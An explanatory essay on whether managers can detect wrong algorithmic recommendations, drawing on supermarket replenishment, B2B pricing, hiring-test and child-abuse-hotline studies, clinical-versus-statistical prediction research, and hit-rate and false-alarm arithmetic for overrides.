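# Whether managers can detect when algorithmic recommendations are wrong

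## What it means to catch a wrong recommendation

Many firms use statistical models to recommend what a manager should do, such as how much of a product to order, what price to set, or which applicant to interview. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. Firms usually allow overrides because they assume that a person close to the work will notice when the model is wrong. Lawmakers have made a similar assumption. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise it, people who oversee AI systems are expected to interpret outputs correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to overtrust them, and override them when necessary.

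The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself lead to better outcomes. Researchers who study managers disagree about how much they help. Some think overrides mostly do harm, while others think managers catch errors because they know things the model does not. A third group expects complementarity, in which person and model together beat either alone, only under particular conditions. Comparing these views requires a fairly exact definition of catching an error.

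### From sales data to an order

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, a study of an upmarket European chain, describes how stores order products such as chilled ready meals. The software uses past sales to forecast demand for the one to seven days that the next delivery has to cover. It then proposes an order that balances the cost of an empty shelf against the cost of holding too much, allowing for the stock already in the store. In each store, one employee per product group confirms or changes each proposal, and the goods arrive two to four days later.

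The balancing step follows the newsvendor rule, named after the street seller who must buy papers before knowing how many will sell. If a missed sale costs *u* and an unsold item costs *o*, the best stock level is the one that meets demand with probability *u*/(*u* + *o*). If a missed sale of a ready meal costs €3 and a wasted tray costs €1, the store should hold enough to meet demand three times out of four. Suppose the forecast is 24 trays, but meeting demand that often takes 29. If 9 trays will be left when the lorry comes, the software proposes ordering 20.

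A price recommendation goes through the same stages. A model predicts how many units would sell at each candidate price, the software picks the price with the highest expected profit, and a manager accepts or changes it. In both cases the prediction is separate from the proposed action, so a good forecast can still lead to a bad recommendation.

### Who may override

The Liquor Control Board of Ontario, a government-owned chain of alcohol shops, gives its store managers only advice. *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains* (Aguirregabiria and Guiton, 2023) describes how headquarters sends each store a suggested quantity for each product, while the store manager decides what to order and when. The European supermarket chain instead presents its proposal as a default. Accepting a default takes less effort, because a manager can let a bad number through by confirming it, without having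 to arrive at a number as a manager given only advice must.

Some firms make overriding harder by requiring a superior's approval or at least a stated reason. Amazon moved in this direction. According to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, the company first gave its forecasts to vendor managers, who decide what to stock, to inform their own judgement. In 2015 the project was named "Hands off the Wheel". The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018) cites people familiar with the project, who said that managers could at first override the software easily but later had to justify each override, and that the push to automate made them reluctant to override it. This press reporting relies mostly on unnamed employees, so it illustrates the arrangement but doesn't measure its effect.

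A person can also approve the machine's work. In *Flowr* (2026), a design for supermarket supply chains, software drafts the purchase orders and a supervisor approves the consolidated order. The software also sets a product aside for human review if confidence in its forecast is below 0.70 or if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80. This saves reviewers' attention, but it catches an error only if the confidence figure is low in that case.

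Under full automation, nobody sees the order before it goes out. Aguirregabiria and Guiton estimated the effect on the Ontario chain, using two years of daily data from 634 stores. In their simulation, central ordering cut ordering and storage costs by 23% on average, but only 3.7% at the median store. But headquarters works with week-old sales data, and the delay cost nearly as much as the change saved, so annual profit rose by 2%. The estimate depends on the assumption that differences between managers are misjudgements of cost when store characteristics cannot explain them, and some of those differences may reflect real local conditions.

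What managers are formally authorized to do can also differ from what they do in practice. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), a newsletter item relaying Business Insider's reporting, reports that warehouse managers have been overriding, disabling or dodging new staffing software, and that Amazon is planning stricter enforcement in response.

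### How a recommendation goes wrong

The proposal of 20 trays might rest on bad data. If six of the nine trays in stock have torn film and will be thrown away, the stock record is too high and the order too small. Amazon had a larger problem of this kind when its system failed to produce forecasts for some basic fashion items, including white socks. According to TheWrap's *Instead of mass firings, the company assigned displaced workers*, a review of the inputs found 58,000 colour categories, and misspelled and non-standard colour names had disrupted the system. In the inventory experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), some orders were lost in transit. The language model advising participants did not always write off these orders, and participants then ordered more than it recommended.

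The model's data may be accurate but lack a fact that matters. If a manager knows that a school has phoned to ask for forty meals on Friday, and the request is not in the data, the manager has private information. The Ontario managers have private information every day because they can see this week's sales, while headquarters works from last week's. At Amazon, the typical case was a brand giving notice of a marketing campaign, which let a manager raise the order ahead of demand that the model had not forecast.

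Recommendations can also be wrong because conditions have changed. If a nearby competitor closes, the sales history describes shoppers who had somewhere else to go, and the store's forecasts will be off until the model is adjusted. Participants in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* tended to depart furthest from the advice just after a spike in demand, which suggests that they were looking for such changes. But people do not always become more careful when conditions change. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, two philosophers at TU Delft, cite an experiment in which lay users without instructions seemed to rely on a model more when the new data differed from its training data.

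A recommendation may also serve the wrong objective. Van Donselaar, Gaur, van Woensel and colleagues (2010) used data on 19,417 item-store combinations to study store managers in a supermarket chain whose ordering software aimed to minimise cost. The managers regularly moved orders from peak days to quieter ones, and the results suggest that the managers added value by accounting for two factors the system ignored. A better demand forecast would not have removed the reason for those overrides. A pricing model has the same weakness if it maximises this week's profit for a firm that cares more about keeping regular customers.

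A recommendation can also turn out badly through bad luck. The store that follows the newsvendor rule in the example will run out of ready meals about one time in four, even with correct data, a complete model and the right objective. Nobody could have detected those cases in advance, because the recommendation was the best one available when the manager saw it. An unusually uncertain forecast may justify a second look, but the uncertainty doesn't show whether this week's demand will be above or below the forecast. By contrast, an attentive manager can find evidence of faulty inputs, missing facts, changed conditions and wrong objectives.

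Anyone who scores managers by how the recommendations turned out will count bad luck as model error. If 40 of 100 bad outcomes were bad luck, a manager who spotted every detectable error would still catch only 60, and could flag the other 40 only by chance.

### Evidence against a recommendation

A manager needs a reason to suspect an error. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) divides such reasons into two types, following the epistemologists Pollock and Cruz. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the system is unreliable in this case. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that its output is wrong.

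One example is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. An operator had forgotten to reset the range on the ship's identification system, so it picked up a different plane on the ground and tagged the airliner as a military aircraft. A warning about the range setting would have been an undercutting defeater, a reason to distrust the system's identification. The commercial flight schedule and the fact that the plane was climbing instead of descending to attack were rebutting defeaters, evidence that the identification was wrong.

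Kotzen's account, which Buijsman and Veluwenkamp adopt, makes these definitions exact using probabilities. Let H be the claim behind a recommendation, E the recommendation and D the new information. D rebuts if it makes H less likely both on its own and in combination with E. D undercuts if it weakens the support that E gives to H. Kotzen measures that support by the logarithm of P(E | H)/P(E | not H), a ratio that compares how likely the recommendation would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

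Suppose high and normal demand are equally likely next weekend, and the software proposes a large order nine times as often when demand will be high as when it will be normal. A manager who sees a large proposal should put the chance of high demand at 90%. If she then learns that the tills double-counted last weekend's sales, and this makes a large proposal only 1.5 times as likely when demand will be high, the chance drops to 60%, not far above the 50% she started with. Suppose instead that the tills are right but the organiser of Saturday's street festival calls to cancel. If such a call is twenty times as likely before a normal weekend as before a busy one, and has no connection with the software, the odds of high demand fall from 9:1 to 9:20, or a 31% chance.

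The faulty tills give the manager a reason to stop relying on the proposal, but they don't show her how much to order. She has to check the data or use her own estimate, which may be worse than the proposal. The cancelled festival, by contrast, gives her a reason to order less. An override based only on an undercutting defeater, such as the faulty tills, is therefore riskier, even when the doubt about the system is fully justified.

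Philosophers disagree about how fundamental the distinction is. Sturgeon has argued that undercutting evidence counts against a belief only if the person also has a belief about what the first one is based on. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects the argument. Whoever is right about justification in general, a manager who hears that the stock count is wrong can act on it only if she knows that the recommendation uses the stock count. In the European supermarket chain, both the forecasting and the optimisation were black boxes to the employees who placed the orders.

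Evidence also has to reach the person who decides. On the Vincennes, the altitude information was on a screen far from the one that tracked the flight path. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp make a similar point about recruiters who use HireVue, a system that scores recorded job interviews. The recruiters could watch the recordings, but they rarely have time. Store managers are probably better placed than either group because they can check the shelf themselves, but a manager who orders hundreds of products a day is also short of time.

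A sound recommendation can look wrong. After a product sells out, recorded sales understate what customers wanted. Good ordering software estimates the lost sales and may propose a larger order than the record seems to justify, so an employee who treats sales as demand will think the order is excessive. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* found that employees cut the proposed order in 21% of cases after a recent stockout and 15% of cases without one, which fits this explanation. These frequencies don't show how many of the cuts were mistakes.

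### One order or the whole system

A manager who notices the torn film can fix the problem by correcting one order. Noticing that the stock records are wrong in every store takes different evidence and often calls for a different remedy. At Amazon, the missing sock forecasts recovered after the colours were standardised. Herbrich, whose team built the forecasts, told TheWrap that vendor managers once decided how many units to buy and now need the skill to work out which inputs may be wrong.

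Individual managers can't easily notice a general decline in a model's accuracy, mostly because they see too few cases. If the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, a manager who handles 40 recommendations a week would see six errors on average instead of four, but chance alone typically moves the weekly count by about two. An analyst who looks at 4,000 recommendations would see 600 errors instead of 400 and would almost certainly notice the change, but would have no way of knowing about the school's telephone call.

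Errors can be hard to detect when nobody compares cases, as with the Dutch tax agency's fraud model, which flagged many people with dual nationality as potential fraudsters. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp report that the official who made the first decision on each application saw only whether the model had flagged it as suspicious, with no reasons and no other source of information. An official could hardly have discovered from one file that nationality was affecting the results, though comparing many files could have revealed it. These were public officials working under a deliberately restrictive design, and most managers in firms have more information.

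Banks treat the wider task as a separate discipline, called model risk management. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued in April 2026, covers both outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened, and ongoing monitoring for changes in products, clients or markets. The regulators also want the experts who challenge a model to have the independence and standing to bring about changes. Business managers have a part because their questions about unexpected results can improve a model, but the guidance does not rely on them alone to find faults. It is not binding and does not cover generative AI.

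### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and the break-even point

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) points out that a person may use private information to improve on a poor recommendation, or may override a correct one. An override is corrective if it replaces a worse decision with a better one, and harmful if it does the reverse. Two rates describe how well a manager can tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations she overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right recommendations she overrides.

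In a hypothetical case, a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, such as whether to reorder a product, and 100 of them are wrong. The manager overrides 60 of the wrong ones, a hit rate of 60%, and 180 of the 900 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always corrects it, and overriding a right one always creates an error. The manager therefore leaves 40 errors in place and adds 180, so the total rises from 100 to 220 even though the manager caught most of the model's mistakes.

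If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *h* is the hit rate, overriding reduces errors only when the false-alarm rate stays below *h* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Here that limit is 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. For a better model with 20 wrong recommendations in 1,000, the same hit rate yields 12 corrections, so the false-alarm rate must stay below 12 out of 980, or 1.2%. A manager whose skill stays the same can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them as the model improves.

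The test is harder to pass when the recommendation is a quantity, because a manager can correctly reject a number and then choose a worse one. If the software proposes 60 trays when 48 would be best, a manager who orders 30 has spotted the error but made the order worse. If only 80% of hits lead to a right decision, the 6.7% limit falls to 5.3%.

Adherence, the share of recommendations that a person follows, does not measure any of this. The manager in the example follows 76%, but someone who overrode 240 recommendations at random would also follow 76% and would end up with about 292 errors. Employees in the European chain left about 79% of proposals unchanged, but their hit rate can't be calculated from that figure. Calculating it requires data on outcomes, and for some decisions the firm can observe the outcome only if it took a particular action, a problem known as selective labels.

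Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing error detection with signal detection theory. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error from the same evidence. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies the theory in two online experiments on how well people check information that an AI system has extracted.

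The manager with the 20% false-alarm rate could override less often. If her suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one, shifted upwards, for wrong ones, then her 60% detection rate and 20% false-alarm rate fix the distance between the curves. With that much sensitivity, her best policy is to override about 12 recommendations in 1,000, of which 7 are wrong and 5 right. This lowers the number of errors to about 98, from the 100 she would make by accepting every recommendation. Overriding less would therefore prevent nearly all of the harm from her false alarms, but a real gain over the algorithm would require better evidence or more skill at judging it.

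The calculation so far assumes that both errors are equally harmful. If leaving a wrong recommendation in place does *k* times as much harm as overriding a right one, the limit on the false-alarm rate is *k* times as high. The manager in the example makes three harmful overrides for each corrective one, so her overrides do as much good as harm when *k* = 3.

| Highest false-alarm rate at a 60% hit rate | *k* = 1/3 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 |
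|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 recommendations wrong | 2.2% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 20 of 1,000 recommendations wrong | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.7% |

In the ready-meal example, a missed sale costs three times as much as a wasted tray, so the limit on false alarms depends on whether the employee is raising or cutting orders. Suppose the errors are large enough that nearly every tray of difference becomes a missed sale or waste. When the wrong proposals are too low, leaving them alone loses sales, while a needless increase only wastes food. *k* is then 3, and with 100 wrong proposals in 1,000, the employee's false-alarm rate can be as high as 20%. When the wrong proposals are too high, the costs are reversed and *k* is 1/3, so the same employee, with the same hit rate, has to keep the false-alarm rate below 2.2%.

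## The view that managers' overrides mostly do harm

People who hold this view doubt that many managers can keep their false alarms under such a limit. They accept that models make mistakes, but they think someone who is free to change a fairly good model's recommendations will introduce more errors than she corrects, so firms would do better with far fewer overrides. The oldest evidence comes from psychology, where researchers have compared professionals with simple formulas since the 1920s.

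### Clinical and statistical prediction

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, a professional considers the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table produces the prediction, so the same facts always give the same result. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) described the statistical method as resting on empirically established relations between the data and the outcome. The data can be of any kind, including a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn, which can be entered into an equation.

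In 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted new students' grades from an aptitude score and the high school record. The counsellors had both figures, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and their own interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well. The gap was wider in Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy, where a 30-item scale, which included many of the psychiatrists' own impressions, correctly predicted the outcome for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff.

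Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed about 20 studies comparing professionals' predictions with statistical ones. The statistical method was at least as accurate in all of them, after correcting a statistical error in one study. Grove and Meehl summarise a later meta-analysis of 136 studies, which Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues published in full in 2000. The studies covered medical diagnosis, parole violations, success in training or employment, and the bankruptcy of firms. Grove and his colleagues counted one side as better only if the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 64 were close to a tie.

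The professionals had an advantage in the comparison, because they had at least as much information as the formula in every study and more in most of them. Experience and years of training made little difference. The eight studies in which the professionals beat the formula had no obvious feature in common, so they don't identify a field in which people reliably do better.

Grove and Meehl count ties between professionals and formulas in favour of formulas because formulas usually cost less. That is a good reason to save professionals' time, but it doesn't show that their judgement does harm. Few of the people studied were managers in firms. The typical study compared a person's prediction with a formula's, so researchers didn't usually test what happened when the person saw the formula's answer and changed it.

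Grove and Meehl try to close that gap with arithmetic. Suppose a professional and a formula each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and disagree about 200 of them. Where they agree, they are right equally often, so any difference in accuracy comes from the 200. If the professional is right in 120 of those cases and the formula in 80, the professional makes 40 fewer mistakes overall. Professionals are rarely more accurate than formulas, so they can't be right in most of the cases where the two disagree. The same holds when professionals believe they have a special reason to disagree, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home.

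The arithmetic is correct, but it covers every disagreement, including those where the professional did not know what the formula predicted. A manager who sees the recommendation first may override it less often and choose better when to do so. Only data on actual overrides can show whether managers do this.

### Why people lose to simple formulas

Part of the explanation is that people are bad at weighing and adding. Meehl pointed out that nobody at a supermarket till estimates the total by looking at the pile of shopping. Predicting how long an applicant will stay in a job also means combining many facts, some more important than others. A person who does this in her head gives some facts too much weight and others too little.

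Managers also weigh the same factors differently from one case to the next. A salesperson might quote a 20% margin on Monday and 16% on Thursday for orders that are alike in every relevant respect. At least one of those prices departs from her usual policy. This inconsistency makes decisions worse even if the policy is good.

People override algorithms too often because they remember the vivid cases. A manager who once avoided an empty shelf by rejecting a recommendation will tell the story for years, but she is less likely to notice or remember the times she spoiled a sound one. Grove and Meehl think this selective memory explains much of professionals' confidence in their experience, and they add that most practitioners get little feedback on their predictions.

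More feedback might not help much. In Goldberg's 1965 study of psychological diagnosis, judges learned immediately after each of 861 trials whether they were right, yet they were still much less accurate than an equation that weighted four variables equally. Grove and Meehl point out that information about past errors can also improve the formula. Once analysts find a fact that predicts the outcome, they can add it to the equation, which will then use it the same way every time, while a person who learns the same lesson may apply it inconsistently.

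### A model of the person who decides

If inconsistency causes much of the error in people's judgements, a model that imitates a person should outperform her. Goldberg tested this in 1970 with 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements, without using the true diagnoses, and found that the equations predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians had. Researchers call this method judgmental bootstrapping. By 1981, Camerer had counted 15 studies that replicated the result on various tasks, although the models' advantage was usually small.

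A little algebra shows why it works. Regression splits a person's judgement into the part that follows her usual policy and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it. Let *R* be the correlation between her actual judgements and the policy, *m* the correlation between the policy and the outcome, and *c* the correlation between the leftover part and the outcome. Her accuracy, measured as the correlation between her judgements and the outcome, is then

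*R* × *m* + √(1 − *R*²) × *c*

Suppose a model built to predict a manager's judgments has a correlation of *R* = 0.8 with those judgments and *m* = 0.5 with the outcome. Let *c* be the correlation between the outcome and the part of her judgments that the model doesn't explain. If that part is pure noise, *c* is zero and her accuracy is 0.40, against 0.50 for the model. She can beat the model only if *c* is above about 0.17, so her departures from her own policy must carry real information about the outcome. People who think overrides do harm expect *c* to be near zero, while people who trust managers' private information expect it to be higher.

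A model can outperform experts without capturing much of their expertise. Dawes and Corrigan found in 1974 that equations with randomly chosen weights did as well as models of clinicians. Most of the gain may therefore come from applying the same rule to every case.

Karlinsky Shichor (2018), in *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, applied the idea at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses. Its salespeople set a price for each request based on changing metal costs, the size of the order, any cutting required and what they know of the customer. Some of that knowledge comes from telephone calls and never reaches a database. Pricing here seems hard for a formula, because a salesperson may hear in a customer's voice how much he is willing to pay.

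Karlinsky Shichor fitted a separate model to the profit margins each salesperson had set in the past. The model was not trained on whether customers had accepted those prices, so it could improve on a salesperson only by applying the salesperson's own policy more consistently. In the field experiment, the salesperson first entered a price. The company's software then showed the model's price for a randomly chosen set of quotes, and the salesperson could adopt it, move partway toward it or ignore it.

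The experiment ran for eight business days and covered more than 2,000 quotes with 4,243 lines, each a request for one product. Gross profit was on average $9.53 higher per line in quotes where the salesperson saw a recommendation, a gain of as much as 10%. Over a full year, that would come to about $1.3 million if the effect lasted. In the published version, *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) attribute the gain to a reduction in biases that shift a salesperson's prices over time.

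Random assignment makes this good evidence that salespeople's unaided prices earned less than they could have. It is weaker evidence about their overrides, because adherence was fairly low and the company never learned how customers would have responded to the recommended prices that salespeople rejected. Salespeople followed the model more often for customers they dealt with frequently and for common product categories, where the model had more of their past decisions to learn from. They may have had some sense of where it was reliable.

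To estimate what would happen if the models set every price, Karlinsky Shichor simulated customers' decisions to accept or refuse each quote. Full automation raised expected profit by 5.3% compared with the salespeople's prices. A mixed scheme raised it by 6.8% by using the model's price for most quotes but keeping the salesperson's when the gap between the two suggested that the model lacked important information. Both figures depend on the estimated demand model. Columbia Business School's summary of the research recommends automation for common orders from repeat customers and human involvement for complex orders and new customers. The simulation supports the view that most pricing should follow the model, but it also suggests that salespeople's prices are more profitable in a minority of cases.

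### Recruiters who overruled a job test

Hiring provides more direct evidence on overrides inside firms. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for a low-skilled service job. They are not allowed to name the job, but they compare it to data entry, test grading and call-centre work. An online questionnaire covered technical and cognitive skills, personality and responses to work situations. An algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. The firms encouraged their recruiters to use the ratings but let them hire whom they preferred.

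The data from after the test's introduction cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers, who were human-resources staff and generally did not supervise the people they hired. The main outcome was job tenure, which matters greatly to these firms because they pay for several weeks of training and the median completed job lasted only 99 days. The test contained useful information. As it spread from one location to another, it lengthened new hires' tenure by about 25%.

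Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often each manager hired against the test's recommendations. They grouped the applicants under consideration by manager, location and month. Within each group, they counted a violation for every pair in which the manager hired the applicant with the worse colour and passed over the one with the better colour. The exception rate is the number of violations divided by the largest number possible in that group.

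Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. Three greens remain unhired, so the yellow hire creates three violations. The worst choice, two reds and a yellow, would create 19, so the exception rate is 3/19, or about 16%. The average in the data was 22%. This rate measures how far hiring departed from the test's ranking, whether the departures were good or bad.

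Managers with higher exception rates hired people who left sooner. Tenure was 6–7% shorter for each one-standard-deviation increase in the rate, or about 10 percentage points. The 6% figure comes from comparing managers at the same location who had similar applicant pools and similar numbers of jobs to fill. By the same estimates, a firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its hires about 15% longer than one whose managers were all at the 90th.

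The interpretation assumes that a well-informed, unbiased manager would hire a yellow applicant over a green one only if she had learned something, perhaps at interview, that outweighed the score. Her exceptions would then improve her hires on average, and managers with more private information would make more exceptions and get better results. In the data, managers who made more exceptions got worse results. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the exceptions must be partly due to bias or error. A manager might prefer people who share her interests, for example, or overrate her ability to judge candidates in an interview. The data do not distinguish bias from honest mistakes.

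Another possible explanation for the pattern is that managers who made many exceptions happened to face unusually weak green applicants. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who started work in a later one. Greens passed over in favour of a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, although that estimate is imprecise. When the manager had chosen a red, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the red, and passed-over yellows 12% longer. This check comes closer to testing individual decisions than the comparison of managers does. But it covers only people who were eventually hired, and applicants who never were may have been different.

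Managers may also have hired yellow applicants after green applicants declined offers. The data don't include job offers, so these hires would be miscounted as overrides. The result held in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of greens, but this only reduces the problem. The study also didn't randomly assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions, so it can't rule out every hidden difference between them.

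Supporters of this view can also cite research on bail judges and a field experiment at a spare-parts retailer. The hiring study is especially relevant to managers because it tracks their actual choices in many firms over a long period. But it does not give their hit rate or false-alarm rate, because nobody knows how long most of the rejected applicants would have stayed.

### Good overrides inside a bad average

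Even if a manager's overrides do harm on average, some of them may be valuable. Suppose that in the example with 200 disagreements, the professional is right in 92 cases and the formula in 108. In 30 of the 200, she knew an important fact that the formula lacked, and she was right in 24 of these. In the other 170, she weighed the usual facts less consistently than the formula did, and she was right in 68. If she followed the formula only in the 30 cases, she would make 18 fewer correct decisions. If she instead kept her own judgment in those 30 and followed the formula in the other 170, she would be right in 126 cases, compared with the formula's 108.

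Grove and Meehl accept that discouraging informed exceptions to a formula might lower accuracy, since it would do nothing about the inconsistent judgements that cause most of the trouble. If research confirmed this, they would teach professionals that the formula usually does better and that they need a very strong reason to depart from it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested the question.

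The hiring results leave the same possibility open. They show that managers who made more exceptions did worse than managers who made fewer, but not that a firm should allow none. A manager's first few exceptions may be her best, and the rest may do the damage. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel, who found conditions under which a firm does best by capping the number of exceptions. They also warn that tighter limits could demoralise managers and would be a mistake for those who have valuable private information.

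Defenders of strict limits reply that a good override is useful to a firm only if someone can recognise it at the time. Nearly every manager who overrides a model believes she has a good reason. Grove and Meehl made a similar point to clinicians who thought the research did not apply to them. If only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, no clinician should assume she is one of them without a record of her own predictions and their outcomes. A manager would need to record the recommendation and her reason for changing it, then check the results over a few hundred cases.

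Managers may also care about something the outcome measure leaves out. For example, a recruiter might accept a shorter stay from someone who will work faster. Hoffman and colleagues tested this using tasks completed per hour by 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people. The estimate was slightly negative, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and consistent with at most a very small gain. Managers were therefore unlikely to be trading tenure for speed, at least where the firms recorded output.

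Output per hour doesn't measure everything a firm might want, such as honesty or helpfulness to colleagues, though helpfulness probably mattered less in these jobs because people worked alone at a single task. An override can also serve a sensible aim that the software leaves out, as when the supermarket managers moved orders away from peak days. People who want fewer overrides would answer that a firm should build such an aim into the software, so that everyone can see it and it applies to every case. That works if the firm shares the aim and can measure it. In the hiring model, an aim that only the manager holds counts as bias, even if it seems reasonable to her.

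Another objection is that formulas go out of date. Grove and Meehl recommend rechecking them periodically and revising them after a major change, such as a new law. They add that professionals also rely on past experience, so a change can mislead them too. This reply is weaker when a manager learns about a change before it appears in the data, since she can adjust at once while the formula stays the same until its next revision.

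The case against overrides is strongest for repeated decisions that resemble past ones and have a measurable outcome. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks, and where managers continue to work with the people they choose. They cite a study by Li and Agha in which reviewers of scientific proposals provided information about quality that was missing from CVs and other quantitative measures.

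## The view that managers catch errors because they see more than the model

The main argument for leaving managers free to override a model is that they may know things that are missing from its data, as the scientific reviewers did. Its supporters can accept that a formula weighs the usual facts better than a person does. They think a model's worst mistakes come from unusual facts, which someone close to the case will often notice. Their best field evidence comes from American child-protection agencies, including one where a software fault gave hotline staff the wrong risk scores.

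### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard example of when to ignore a statistical prediction. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone who hears this should predict that he will stay at home, however accurate the formula has been.

An analyst could add broken legs to the formula, but burst pipes and sick children would also keep the professor at home, and the analyst could never list every such event. Each is so rare that past data contain few or no examples of it. A person doesn't need such data to know that a broken leg would keep the professor at home.

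The example justifies an override only if the fact matters enough to change the decision. With a headache, the professor might be 70% likely to go instead of 90%, but the best yes-or-no prediction would still be that he goes. Smaller facts matter more when the recommendation is a quantity, because a store manager who expects slightly fewer customers can order slightly fewer trays.

What the manager knows must also be missing from the model. If the ordering software has already raised its forecast for a bank holiday and the manager adds 20 trays for the same reason, she counts the holiday twice. Managers can easily make this mistake when nobody has told them what goes into the forecast.

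The person also has to recognise a broken leg without mistaking many lesser troubles for one. Suppose the formula predicts that 1,000 people will go to the cinema. Ten of them have broken legs and stay at home, and the formula is right about 90% of the rest. An observer overrides the prediction for those ten and for 30 others with colds or sore ankles that don't affect whether they go. She corrects 13 predictions, because three of the 30 would have stayed at home anyway, but she makes 27 correct ones wrong. Her overrides reduce errors only if she mistakes no more than 12 lesser troubles for broken legs for every ten real ones she spots, so at least 44% of the people she overrides must have broken legs.

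Grove and Meehl doubted that professionals could be this selective. Researchers can rarely check, because they seldom know which of the outputs people saw were wrong. The hotline study is an exception because its researchers could work out what the tool should have shown.

### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its hotline staff a tool that scores the risk to children from 1 to 20. A hotline worker hears what the caller says and decides whether the county should investigate the family. She can also search hundreds of items of official data, including earlier welfare cases and criminal records. The score summarises this data but doesn't take account of what the caller says.

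The score comes from two models. One predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other predicts whether someone will call the hotline about the child again. The tool puts each prediction on the 20-point scale and shows the highest score that either model gives to any child in the case. If the removal model gives any child a score of 18 or more, the tool flags the case for mandatory investigation. A worker who doesn't want to investigate a flagged case needs a supervisor's approval.

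The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros in place of the real values, so a family with a long history could look like a family with none. Many of the scores that staff saw were wrong, though most were close to the right value. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared these scores with those the models give with the correct data. They analysed 11,802 referrals (calls about one or more children). They left out cases that the law required staff to investigate and families already under investigation.

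Staff responded to the tool by changing which referrals they investigated, though they investigated about 45% both before and after its introduction. Among cases whose corrected score called for a mandatory flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

When the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, staff investigated almost 60% of cases, compared with about 30% of other cases with displayed scores in that range. If staff had relied on the score alone, they would have treated the two groups alike. The results of the investigations suggest that they had good reason to treat them differently. More than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

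Staff caught far fewer of the scores that were too high. They were clearly less likely to investigate a case with an overstated score only in the top band. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool flagged as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all the cases it flagged as mandatory. This difference is modest, given that staff had both the call and the family's records to go on.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained calculation errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offences they were more likely to go along with recommendations that were mistakenly low. A firm whose managers catch one kind of error therefore can't assume that they also catch the reverse. For example, store employees who spot orders that are too small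 may still let excessive ones through.

### Good decisions without noticing the fault

Hotline workers could have produced these results without noticing that any score was wrong. A worker who relies on the call and the records, and never looks at the score, might investigate 60% of high-risk families and 30% of medium-risk ones. If the fault made some high-risk families look medium-risk, she would still investigate 60% of them. Someone who later compared her decisions with the scores would find that she "overrode" the understated scores twice as often as correct medium-risk scores.

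The real staff changed their decisions when the tool arrived, so they can't all have been ignoring it. But they may have formed their own view of each case and given the score only a little weight. Among families whose corrected score called for a flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever score the tool showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If staff had started from the score and looked for reasons to reject it, the largest errors would probably have misled at least some of them.

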